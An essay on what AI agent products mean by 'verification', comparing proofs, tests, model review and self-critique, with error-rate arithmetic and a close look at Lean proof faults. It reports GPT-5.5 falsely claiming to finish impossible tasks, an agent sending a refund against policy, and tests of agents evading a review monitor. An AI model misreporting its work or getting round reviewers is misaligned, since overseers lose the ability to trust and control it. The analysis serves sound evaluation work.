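# What may honestly be called verification in AI agent safety products

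## Four kinds of check that are called verification

In engineering, verification means checking whether a system or its output meets a stated requirement. Companies that sell safety products for AI agents often use the word more loosely. Their advertising calls an agent's work "verified", or mentions a "trust layer", a marketing term for software that checks, filters or records what an agent does. Neither phrase identifies a method. The check might be a mathematical proof, a test run, a review by a different AI model, or the same model rereading its own answer, and these support very different claims.

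The buyer is paying for assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim together with the supporting evidence. How much assurance a "verified" label provides depends on the check behind it and on how often that check passes bad work.

### Agents and the demand for checks

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a proposal for building checks into agents, describes a cycle in which the model receives a goal, calls a tool, reads the result, and continues until it decides it has finished. In the usual design, the same model also judges whether the result is good enough, and nothing outside the loop can reject that result.

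The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines agents similarly in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions, sometimes with little or no human oversight. Agents can now work for hours on their own, and NIST lists writing code, managing email and shopping among their uses. They also handle other people's money. On November 30, 2026, Amazon's cloud business announced new features for its customer-service agents, whose jobs include refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

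A company that puts such a system in front of customers is responsible for what the system does. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts a case that Air Canada lost in 2024. The airline's chatbot had told a bereaved customer, Jake Moffatt, to buy a full-fare ticket and claim a discount within 90 days, under a policy that did not exist. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal member hearing the case called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot could only give information, but an agent with access to the payment system could have paid out under the invented policy before any employee noticed.

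Checks already on the market have not reassured buyers. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 140 readers and panel members by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organizations test AI features before release, 61% had seen at least one feature pass internal tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. This figure does not measure how often tested features fail. Among those deploying autonomous agents, 56% allowed some changes to live systems on automated checks alone or were building toward it, down from 75% in July. Respondents selected themselves, and the July and August surveys covered different groups, so the size of the drop deserves little weight.

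A check that catches accidental errors may do poorly against an attacker who looks for the errors it misses. NIST's list of risks includes hostile instructions hidden in data that an agent reads, backdoors planted in the model, and models that pursue the wrong objective even though nobody has tampered with them.

### A refund agent and its specification

A check needs something to check against. The specification is the written requirement, in words or in logic, that a check compares the work against. Take a shop whose support agent can issue refunds under this one:

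- it may refund an order only once;
- it may send the money only to the original payment method;
- it may act only after the customer confirms.

Researchers already use similar rules. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, includes a retail policy that requires the agent to list the details of an action and get an explicit "yes" before changing the database. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) uses a retail rule that allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the account. In one scenario, a malicious customer who had paid by credit card asked for the refund to go to a PayPal account, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, tried to send it there.

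*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's tool call can be well formed and still violate a policy, because whether the policy allows the action depends on records outside the call, such as who owns the order, whether it has arrived, and how the customer paid. A check that looks only at the call's form will pass a call that violates the policy in this way.

Verification checks whether the agent kept the three rules, while validation checks whether those rules are what the users need. NASA's systems engineering handbook phrases the two as questions: "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" Suppose a customer returns one item from an order in March and another from the same order in April. The "only once" rule forbids the April refund. An agent that refuses it has met its specification, but the customer has good reason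 to complain. Verification can't find this mistake because it compares the agent with the rule, and the mistake is in the rule itself.

Some checks also need formalization, which means translating a rule from ordinary language into logic. "At most one completed refund per order number" is easy to translate, but "the customer confirms" is harder because it's unclear whether "fine, whatever, just do it" counts as confirmation, or a yes followed by a question about postage.

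### The four checks

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a system meets a formal specification in every case the specification covers. Of the four kinds of check, only this one can cover cases nobody has tried. In the shop, the natural thing to verify is the ordinary program between the language model and the payment system. A proof could establish that no sequence of requests to that program produces a second refund on the same order. The proof relies on a trusted base, which is everything it assumes to be correct, including the proof checker, the compiler, the runtime and the input data. If the order database records a refund under the wrong number, the customer still gets paid twice even though the theorem holds.

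Test execution means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what was expected. A tester can play a customer who asks for a second refund, or who wants the money on a different card, and then check the database to see where the money went. Passing tests show that the refund agent followed its rules in the conversations the testers tried. They exercise the real system, including the language model, whereas a proof about the payment program covers only that program. But language models can respond differently to slightly different wording, and customers will use wordings that no tester thought of.

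Independent model review means having a different AI model judge an agent's work. The reviewer gets the conversation and the refund policy and returns a verdict. It could establish that a second model, reading the same exchange, found a confirmation and saw no broken rule. This is useful where the other methods struggle, since a model can read "fine, whatever" in context. But the two models may have correlated errors, meaning they tend to be wrong on the same cases. If both mistake sarcasm for consent, their agreement is no evidence that the customer consented to the refund.

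In same-model self-critique, the model that produced an agent's work also judges it, either in the same conversation or in a fresh context, meaning a new session where it does not see that conversation. This check is cheap and easy to add. A pass establishes that the model raised no objection to its own refund when asked again. The model may well repeat whatever misunderstanding led it to issue the refund.

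The strength of a check depends on more than who does it. The software engineer Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, argues that a check gets stronger when the checker looks at a different representation of the work. For example, the agent in Cursor, a coding tool, writes code for a screen, starts the application, takes a screenshot and inspects it. The same model does all of this, yet the screenshot can expose a misplaced button that rereading the code would not. Meiklejohn overstates the benefit in claiming that the agent cannot then make the same mistake twice, because an agent that misunderstood which button the user wanted will also check for the wrong button in the screenshot. The ranking is also a practitioner's judgment, not a measured result. Still, it suggests that the refund agent's model has weaker evidence when it rereads its own message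 saying "I have refunded your card" than when it looks up the transaction.

Many agents also have what Afoud and Wu call a gate, an ordinary program that accepts or rejects the agent's work by a fixed rule. In the shop, it could check that each proposed refund goes to the payment method on record before any money moves. A gate decides one case at a time, so having one does not entitle a seller to claim a proof about its code, which would cover every case.

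### The dispute over the word

Engineers used "verification" broadly long before AI companies used it in marketing. NASA recognizes four methods: test, analysis, inspection and demonstration. Analysis can mean a simulation. Inspection can be as simple as looking at a safety pin to see whether it has a red "Remove Before Flight" flag. For software, a separate NASA handbook adds review, evaluation and assessment. The developer that built a product often verifies it, with customers and quality staff taking part. Published standards also have formal definitions of the term.

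The best argument for calling checks short of proof "verification" is that most of what matters about a system will never be proved, and people still have to decide whether to launch. SEBoK's *System Verification*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, starts from the observation that trained people doing a familiar operation make around one to three errors an hour at best. An inspection that catches half of those errors is well worth doing, but restricting the word to proofs would exclude it, along with most of what spacecraft engineers do before a flight.

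Even the broad usage has requirements, which sellers who appeal to it tend to overlook. NASA expects a plan, acceptance criteria for each requirement, and a report of any result that differs from the requirement. Under SEBoK, verification requires tangible evidence from techniques such as measurement or testing. A model that rereads its answer without checking it against a written requirement or leaving a record would probably not qualify, even under this broad usage.

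A stricter camp would reserve the strong words for checkers that never pass a wrong answer. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) defend this view most fully in *Position*, although the word they restrict is "certified". They would call a system certified only if every output passes a symbolic constraint check, meaning a check against explicit rules, before it reaches the user. Their test case is Sudoku. A neural network called SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it had trained on, but only 3.2% when the puzzles had fewer starting digits, though the rules were the same. A simple program can check a finished grid in under a millionth of a second. They propose checking every grid the network produces and calling a conventional solver when one fails, so that no wrong grid reaches the user, however bad the network is.

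Their central argument is that accuracy is an average over many outputs, while the user has only one. Even if a model is right 99.9% of the time, that figure alone doesn't show whether this answer is an exception, but a rule check can. They regard self-checking as circular, because the model judges the answer with the same learned habits that produced it. They also say that even strong learned judges accept too many wrong answers to meet their threshold of under 1% violations.

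This is persuasive for Sudoku and for "only once", but harder to apply elsewhere. Kong and colleagues limit the claim to problems where people can state the hard constraints, where checking is much easier than solving, and where violations have serious consequences. They answer the objection that real requirements are messier by saying that a system can enforce the rules it has and approximate the rest, which is better than enforcing nothing. That is reasonable, but a product that does this should call only part of its work certified. Their own examples also fall short of the standard that a verifier never passes a wrong answer. They count unit tests as a verifier for generated code, and cite a system that reached 91% on a programming benchmark using tests the model wrote for itself. Such tests are a good check, but a program can pass a handful of them and still be wrong on the next input.

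The third position is that products should use deterministic checks (fixed rules that give the same verdict on the same input) wherever the question has an exact answer, and model judgment only where the question needs judgment. It is less about who may use the word "verification". For example, a lookup can establish whether order 1234 already has a refund. Asking a language model instead adds a chance of error where there was none, and the cause of a model's error can be hard to find. A failed rule is much easier to trace and repair. But deciding whether the customer agreed requires interpreting language, which a list of approved phrases will do badly.

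Some evidence supports the division of labour. *OpenComputer* (2026), a project on agents that operate desktop software, compared two automated graders with human annotators on 120 completed tasks. The programmed checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and a model acting as judge matched it on 95. The programs could inspect the application's state directly, while the model had to infer it from screenshots, so part of the gap comes from access to evidence. Afoud and Wu ran a pilot in which deterministic gates made eight of the nine corrections, at no extra cost per run. The pilot covered only 47 runs with one small model, and they call the numbers directional.

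Afoud and Wu also try to say when a check on an agent deserves to be called verification. The verdict must be binding and must come from a component separate from the one that did the work. Each check must address one level of the specification, such as a single step or the final answer. Retries must be limited, and when they run out, the agent must decline to answer and name the level that failed. A new call to the same model with restricted inputs counts as a separate component, and in their pilot the judge was the same model. They also point out that a deterministic gate gives repeatable results, but its rule can still be wrong, so it will always pass any error that the rule fails to express.

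All three camps would want a program to enforce "only once" and "original payment method" for the refund agent. They disagree about the customer's confirmation. The strict camp would leave it uncertified, and the others would give it to a reviewer. The shop could mostly solve this by adding a "Confirm refund" button, which would record consent as a database entry that a gate can read. Whether customers understand what they are pressing would then be a question for validation. Where no button is possible, the broad definition seems the workable one, provided that anyone who uses the word "verified" names the method and the requirement each time, since those are the two facts a buyer most needs.

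### What an accepted output is worth

A checker's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong or unsafe outputs that it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. A seller should quote both, because it is easy to get either one to zero by ignoring the other. For example, a program that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but a false rejection rate of 100%.

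The buyer wants to know something slightly different, namely how likely an output is to be right given that the checker accepted it. Let *p* be the agent's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right before any check. Let *a* be the share of right outputs that the checker accepts, which is one minus the false rejection rate, and let *f* be the false acceptance rate. Out of everything the agent produces, a share *p·a* is right and accepted, and a share *(1 − p)·f* is wrong and accepted. So the share of accepted outputs that are right is

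**p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f)**

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 refund decisions and gets 800 right (*p* = 0.80), and the checker accepts 95% of the right ones, or 760. If the checker also accepts 70% of the wrong ones (*f* = 0.70), 140 wrong decisions get through. About 84% of the 900 decisions labeled "verified" are then right, compared with 80% without the checker. If *f* = 0.05, only 10 wrong decisions get through, and about 99% of the accepted ones are right. The shop sees the same label in both cases, and both checkers reject the same 40 correct decisions.

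The same arithmetic for other agents and checkers, with *a* still at 0.95:

| False acceptance rate *f* | Agent right 50% of the time | Agent right 80% of the time | Agent right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.70 | 57.6% | 84.4% | 96.3% |
| 0.30 | 76.0% | 92.7% | 98.4% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the top row, the checker accepts wrong outputs at the same rate as right ones, so the label adds no information. The bottom row is the strict camp's standard, where the agent's accuracy does not appear in the formula. This is why Kong and colleagues treat the difference as one of kind, not degree.

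The rows in between can mislead a buyer. With a good agent (95% accurate) and a poor checker (*f* = 0.70), 96.3% of accepted outputs are right. With a bad agent (50% accurate) and an excellent checker (*f* = 0.05), 95.0% are right. When a vendor advertises that 96% of verified outputs are correct, the verification may therefore have added almost nothing to the agent's own accuracy, and the figure means little unless the vendor also reports *p*.

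In the formula, "right" means right according to the specification, so the case of the angry customer from April counts as a success. The rate *f* is an average over whatever errors the tester used. A checker might catch nearly every refund to the wrong card but miss most of the false confirmations. Its overall rate would then depend on the mix of errors, which an attacker would choose. The values here are illustrations, and the real ones have to come from experiments.

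Correlated errors also limit how much a buyer gains by adding checkers. If two reviewers, each with *f* = 0.30 and *a* = 0.95, must both approve a refund and they err independently, a wrong refund gets past both only 9% of the time. With an 80% accurate agent, about 97.6% of the accepted refunds are then right. If the reviewers err on exactly the same cases, the figure is 92.7%, the same as with one reviewer, so the shop gains nothing by paying for the second.

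## What products mean when they say "verified"

A buyer who wants real values for these error rates will seldom find them in what vendors publish. Vendors' public wording shows what they promise and sometimes what they run.

The examples below come from launches of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models and from recent announcements of trust, record-keeping and identity products for agents. They are not a random sample and lean toward large developers, so they cannot show how common any practice is. They also omit dedicated code-review tools, products in which one company's model reviews another's, and services that confirm which program ran, although vendors sell all three. Public wording doesn't show how well a product works either, because a company may have a good checker and say nothing about its errors.

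### Models that check their own work

Anthropic makes the plainest claim. On its page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, its most capable generally available model, it writes that the model "questions and verifies its own work". It adds that the model "tests its own work as it goes" in coding and "verifies that each change did what it expected" in data analysis.

These phrases cover at least two kinds of check. When a model runs a test, the result comes from outside the model, but "questions" may mean only that the model rereads what it wrote. If the check is against "what it expected", the model also sets the requirement. For example, the shop's refund agent might expect the money to go to a PayPal account and see it arrive there. The change would then have done what the agent expected but broken the shop's policy.

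The page has many other numbers, including a score of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark. But a benchmark score measures the model's final output, after any checking. To learn what the checking contributed, a buyer would need the same model's score without it or a count of the wrong answers it let through, and Anthropic gives neither on the page.

OpenAI used similar language in April 2026. *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) invites users to hand over a messy task and "trust it to plan, use tools, check its work". The introduction to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds that the model "keeps going until it's done". The model therefore decides when the work is finished, as in the usual agent loop that Afoud and Wu describe. The system card's line is a product description, but a reader could easily take it for a test result because developers use system cards to report their safety tests.

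OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes the more concrete claim that the model can build a site and then "run frontend QA checks" to confirm that "all the features" work. These quality assurance (QA) checks are test execution. "All the features" is more than a test run can support, since a model that clicks through a checkout page tries only some products and some cards. In a heading on its newest launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises "professional outputs that match industry standards", which describes a result without identifying a check.

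In *The Verification Theatre* (2026), independent researcher Ivan Phan collects more wording of this kind. Phan quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4.7 "devises ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back" and Google's statement that agents in Antigravity, its coding tool, "validate execution through browser-based computer use". Google's "validate" is verification in the engineering sense, because the agent checks only whether the application runs.

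Phan argues that the labs are selling a capability that independent measurement "consistently fails to detect" as distinct from cheaper alternatives. The most relevant evidence Phan cites is a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of impossible coding tasks, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. This seems to conflict with the developer's claim that the model checks its work until it's done. But the test counts false reports, and a model could check its work, find that it had failed, and report success anyway. Other items on Phan's list, such as rising running costs and invented citations in legal research tools, have even less to do with self-checking. Phan is right to ask for evidence behind the wording, but it would take experiments on self-critique itself to show whether the capability is missing.

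How much a model checks its own work depends partly on the customer's prompt, so two companies using the same model may get different amounts of checking. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 checks its own work better than earlier models did, and tells developers to drop the verification instructions they wrote for those models because they cause Opus 5 to "over-verify". For Claude Fable 5, the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, relays advice to give the model success criteria to check its results against. This leaves the customer to write the specification, and without one the model has to infer what the customer wanted.

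### Reviewers and teams of agents

Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, describes a feature Google is previewing in Antigravity that lets a team of agents divide up a project and "check one another's work". This may be independent review, but using several agents does not guarantee that. If every agent runs on the same Gemini model, the check is same-model self-critique in a fresh context. The reviewing agent would share the first agent's training and probably many of its blind spots.

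OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature called Auto-review, which can deny an action. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement for business customers describes it as "automated review of potentially unsafe or unauthorized tool calls". The announcement also mentions confirmation policies, which can require a person's approval before a consequential action. In the refund shop, Auto-review would give the proposed payment a second check, and a confirmation policy would send it to a person for approval.

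A denial is only useful if the agent respects it. OpenAI reports testing this by making Auto-review easy to evade and giving the agent a task it could complete only by evading review. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a denial. This test doesn't show whether Auto-review denies the right things.

### Proof, and platforms that promise it

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code as "a breakthrough in verifying complex software at depth", using "verifying" in its strictest sense. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote over three million lines of proof about the core cryptographic protections in Signal, the messaging app. The proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody has to trust the agents' own opinion of their work.

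*Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the work covered a harness, a program built for the test that handles one-to-one sessions and messaging, rather than all of libsignal, Signal's code library. The article puts the proof at about 6.5 million lines, but a line count is a poor guide to what a theorem covers. Because the proof is about a messaging program, it does not establish that an agent will behave well, although some vendors do apply logic to agents' answers, as Amazon does with its Automated Reasoning checks.

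"Proof" has a looser meaning in customer service. On November 2, 2026, Cyara announced a "trust platform" for customer experience (CX). The Agile Brand Guide's *Cyara Launches Agentic CX Trust Platform* (2026) describes it in the headline as providing "Independent Proof of Quality and Compliance on Every Live Agent Conversation". The headline and summary don't identify a method, or a policy that conversations would have to comply with. "Independent" is also ambiguous, so a buyer should ask what it means. It could mean that Cyara did not build the agent, which reduces the conflict of interest, or that the checker uses a different model, which might reduce correlated errors.

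The summary also says that companies can catch a failure "the moment it happens" and "make sure it never happens twice". Catching a mistaken refund as it happens may be too late, unless the platform can hold the payment. Preventing any repeat is harder, because a fix has to cover every variation of the failure, including wordings no customer has used yet.

| Product | Wording | Check underneath | Who or what performs it | Error rate given with the claim |
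|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | "questions and verifies its own work" | Self-critique, plus tests it runs | The same model | None |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | "check its work" | Self-critique; no method named with the claim | The same model | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | "run frontend QA checks" | Test execution on a website | The same model, if it built the site | None |
| Codex Auto-review (OpenAI) | "automated review" of tool calls | Review of the agent's actions | An automated reviewer | Bad outcomes with and without review |
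| Antigravity with Gemini 3 (Google) | "validate execution", quoted by Phan | Test execution in a browser | The agent that wrote the code | None |
| Antigravity agent teams (Google) | "check one another's work", in Franzen's description | Review by a model | Other agents on the team | None |
| AlphaProof Code (Google DeepMind) | "verifying complex software at depth" | Formal proof | The Lean proof checker | None; scope is the more useful disclosure |
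| Agentic CX Trust Platform (Cyara) | "Independent Proof of Quality and Compliance" | None named in headline or summary | Not identified there | None there |

The last column covers only what accompanies the claim. A company may publish more elsewhere, for instance in a system card, or give figures to customers who ask.

### The one before-and-after comparison

Auto-review is the only entry with figures for the same agent with and without the check. OpenAI ran its models on an internal set of computer tasks selected to provoke misbehavior. The score measures bad outcomes, such as exposing confidential information or deleting data. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% without Auto-review and 1.8% with it. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 22.0% without it and 4.3% with it.

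These results are for the agent and the reviewer together, so a buyer still needs the reviewer's false acceptance rate. As a rough estimate, if the only effect of review was to stop bad actions, it let through 4.3 of every 22.0 bad actions by Sol, or about 20%, and 1.8 of every 2.4 by Astra, or 75%.

I would not lean on the second number, which rests on a gap of 0.6 percentage points.

The business announcement attributes the improvement to both confirmation and review, so the figures may not isolate the reviewer's effect. Still, the contrast suggests that a false acceptance rate depends on both the checker and the agent it checks. A better agent makes fewer obvious mistakes, and its remaining mistakes may be ones the reviewer also finds hard to see. A vendor that measured its checker on an older agent should therefore measure it again on the current one.

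The comparison also leaves out false rejections. OpenAI acknowledges on the launch page that extra safety checks can "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", but doesn't say how often this happens.

### Products that verify something else

Some products use "verification" to mean something other than checking an agent's work. Anthropic uses the word both ways on one page. It says Claude Fable 5.2 "verifies its own work", and it also invites security teams to apply to a "Cyber Verification Program", which vets customers for access to advanced capabilities. Google's Gemini app, in an example from Phan, has verification features that help establish where content came from by looking for SynthID signals, which are watermarks in AI-generated content.

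Identity products are the easiest to confuse with safety checks, because they concern the agent itself. *Who verifies the verifier?* (Singal, 2026) presents the approach of Indicio, a company that wants to give agents identities and delegated authority through verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements. The shop could sign one stating that a cryptographic key belongs to its refund agent and that the agent may issue refunds. When the agent contacts the payment company, it shows that it holds the key, and the payment company checks the shop's signature.

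This keeps an impostor from ordering refunds in the shop's name and lets the payment company identify whom to hold responsible. But no step checks the order, the customer's answer or the destination card, so the signature is equally valid on a correct refund and a wrong one. An agent that has followed hostile instructions hidden in a customer's email also passes, because it still holds its key.

The formula for accepted outputs gives the same result. An identity check accepts an authorized agent's right and wrong actions at the same rate, so *f* equals *a*, and the share of accepted actions that are right becomes

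**p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·a) = p**

If 80% of the agent's refunds are right, then 80% of its refunds with a confirmed identity are right.

Authorization can do somewhat more. Suppose the credential limits the agent to refunds of up to $100, and the payment company compares each request with that limit. This is a real check against one written requirement. It would stop a $5,000 refund but allow a $40 refund that the customer never confirmed.

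Other services verify that a given program ran unaltered. They usually use remote attestation, in which the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program as it loads and signs the result. An outsider can then compare the fingerprint with that of the expected version, which can reveal a swapped or modified program. But an unaltered program still has its original bugs, and an unaltered language model can issue a correct refund in one conversation and a wrong one in the next.

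Records can also pass verification even when the work they describe would fail it. *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Action State released open-source tools in October 2026 for companies whose agents do business with each other. One tool, EvidenceBook, gives each party a signed history of its own side of a transaction. The buyer records what it asked for and paid, the seller records what it accepted and reported delivering, and the two can compare entries to find conflicts or gaps. Cryptographic checkpoints make later changes detectable.

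A second tool, Countersign, is an "independent verification service" that checks the cryptography and structure of these records and signs its findings. It does not certify that the claimed outcomes occurred or that the evidence is complete. The company's founder, Steven Mih, also says plainly that preserving a record does not make its contents accurate. Gillin confuses the point by writing that EvidenceBook verifies that reported events "actually occurred", because a signature cannot establish that.

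Action State's third tool, Terms Packs, comes closest to checking the work. Each pack sets out requirements and methods for evaluating them, and the results list which ones the recorded work met, which it missed, and which the tool could not evaluate. The first pack covers obligations under the European Union's AI Act. A pack for the refund shop could compare the recorded refund with the recorded payment method. But if the only evidence of the customer's confirmation is an entry in which the agent wrote "customer confirmed", the tool would be relying on the agent's word.

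## What a proof about a program covers

Formal proof, which Google DeepMind used on Signal, gives a buyer far more assurance than a model's opinion of its own answers, but only about the program and the requirement named in the theorem. When an AI agent attacked one proved program in 2026, both faults it found were outside what the theorem covered.

### From a specification to a checked proof

Someone first writes the specification in logic, then states a theorem, the claim that a particular program meets the specification. A person or an AI system constructs a proof, usually with software that fills in the routine steps, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Lean, the language of the Signal proofs, works this way. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, because the kernel should accept it only if every step follows from the rules of the logic.

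Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, uses a very small program as an example in a set of slides. It adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Given 0, it returns 0, and given any larger *n*, it returns *n* plus its own answer for *n* − 1. Write S(*n*) for the answer. The specification is the school formula for such sums, arranged to avoid fractions:

**2·S(n) = n·(n + 1), for every whole number n**

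A tester could run the program for every *n* up to a million and see the formula hold each time. But these tests would all pass even if a careless or malicious programmer had added a line that returns 0 when *n* is 1,000,003.

The proof has two parts. When *n* is 0, both sides of the formula are 0. Now suppose the formula holds for some number *n*. The program computes S(*n* + 1) as (*n* + 1) + S(*n*), so

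**2·S(n + 1) = 2(n + 1) + n(n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)**

which is the formula for *n* + 1. Since it holds for 0, it holds for 1, and therefore for 2, and so on without end. With the rogue line in place, the second part fails, because S(1,000,003) is no longer 1,000,003 plus the previous answer. No valid proof exists, and the kernel will reject anything offered as one.

The formula is about ideal whole numbers, which have no upper limit. If a program is written in a language that stores each number in 64 bits, a large enough sum wraps around to a small one, so a theorem about ideal numbers does not cover that program.

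A kernel will also accept a proof of something useless. Suppose the refund shop's specification is that every refund the payment program makes goes to the original payment method. A program that never makes a refund meets it. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, gives the extreme case, a specification logically equivalent to "true". Every program meets it, and the proof takes a single step. A vendor could then advertise a formally verified product without lying about the proof, so a buyer has to read the theorem.

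### The lean-zip experiment

zlib is a compression library written in the language C. In 2026, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of it in Lean, and proved theorems about their code. The main theorem concerns any data smaller than one gigabyte. If lean-zip compresses the data, at any compression level, and then decompresses the result, the original comes back exactly.

No test could try all those inputs. But a compressor and decompressor that copied their input unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, since it does not require the compressed data to be smaller. The theorem also does not cover damaged or hostile files that lean-zip's compressor never produced. lean-zip is not a copying program, since it has other theorems about the compression format and de Moura reports that it passed the test suite. In his slides, de Moura writes that the AI "proved the code correct", and then, more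 exactly, "Round-trip correctness, every compression level, machine-checked". A product label should use the more exact wording.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Its author removed lean-zip's optional links to the original C library and deleted the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent testing the code would not give up if it learned that the code was "correct". The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, along with tools that detect memory misuse, and wrote 48 attack files by hand, modeled on known weaknesses in zlib.

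After 105,823,818 executions, the agent had found no memory faults in the verified code. It had found two faults elsewhere.

The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program runs on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes of memory, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The sum has to fit into 64 bits. If *n* is the largest number that fits, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them, overwriting the memory beyond. A crafted ZIP file of 156 bytes could trigger this, and the fault affected every version of Lean up to that time. The runtime is part of the trusted base because every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works correctly.

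The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which opens ZIP files. A ZIP file declares the size of its contents, and the parser requested that much memory without checking it against the actual file size. A tiny file that declared several exabytes of contents therefore crashed the program. The agents had proved nothing about the parser, so the fault did not contradict any theorem. A product description that calls the whole library verified would hide this missing specification.

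The crafted file reached the runtime through the parser, so a simple size check in the parser would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip. Other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the runtime fault.

The absence of memory faults is impressive, but the theorems don't fully explain it. Lean prevents most misuse of memory even in code without theorems, and the unproved parser had no memory corruption either. The main theorem rules out wrong answers, most of which would be missed by fuzzers that watch for crashes. The experiment therefore tested what surrounds the proofs better than it tested the proofs themselves. The post's author compares it to an earlier fuzzing project on CompCert, a partly verified compiler, which found bugs in the unverified front end and none in the verified optimization passes.

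### Faults in Lean itself

A bug in the kernel is worse than a bug in the runtime because it can cause the kernel to accept a false theorem. Logicians call this a soundness bug. A single one is enough to make every statement provable, since any statement follows from a contradiction.

Lean's developers fixed several bugs in the summer of 2026. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), dated July 22, describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean lets users write metaprograms, which are programs that construct proofs or change how Lean reads a file. A malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of "false". The developers add that such a program could already be used to fake proofs in cruder ways.

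Six days later, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) fixed a worse bug. Ramana Kumar had published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences, produced with help from an AI. The kernel should have checked every argument in a certain kind of definition, but one argument disappeared before the check, so a nonsensical argument in that position could be used to prove anything. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour. The notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on August 10, list fixes for further soundness bugs found in the weeks that followed.

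*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, bypasses the kernel instead. It "proves" the theorem in a few lines of Lean, whereas Anthropic's genuine Lean proof runs to 13 million lines. The trick uses a function that extracts part of a string. When the function is called to extract one byte at an extremely distant position, its logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

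Lean's kernel normally works from a function's logical definition, but a proof can save time by running the calculation as compiled code and accepting the answer. Trail of Bits did a calculation both ways and used the results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from that falsehood, including Fermat's theorem and its negation. Lean's editor still displayed its usual blue check marks beside the result.

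### Inspecting the axioms and using a second checker

An axiom is a statement that a proof uses without proving it, and Lean has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard axioms as harmless. An unfinished proof adds an entry called sorryAx to the list, and an answer taken from compiled code adds one with "_native" in its name. The Fermat proof had the three standard axioms and one native entry, so anyone who ran the command would have seen that the proof depended on the compiler.

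The list of axioms doesn't help when the kernel itself has a bug. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which the developers now use to catch the Collatz bug in other checkers, notes that the bug allowed a proof of "false" with no axioms.

For proofs that may be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. The buyer, or somebody the buyer trusts, writes a file containing the theorem but no proof, and the supplier submits a file with both. Comparator builds the supplier's file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do little harm, and exports the proof as plain data. It then checks that the theorem and all its definitions match the buyer's file exactly, that the proof uses no forbidden axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. In its strictest mode, it also runs independently written kernels.

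Comparator would have rejected the Fermat proof because of its extra axiom, and the bug fixed on July 22 did not affect it, but the Collatz bug did. A week-old version of nanoda, an outside kernel, also accepted the disproof, according to extracts from the developers' postmortem that skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. nanoda checked the argument that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. The current version of nanoda would have caught it. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same mistake as the official kernel because its handling of these definitions was copied from there. The remedy for such correlated errors is a second kernel that does not derive from the first.

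A kernel bug does not invalidate proofs written in good faith, because they don't exploit it. A vendor can recheck an old proof with a repaired kernel, so a buyer should ask which kernel version last accepted it.

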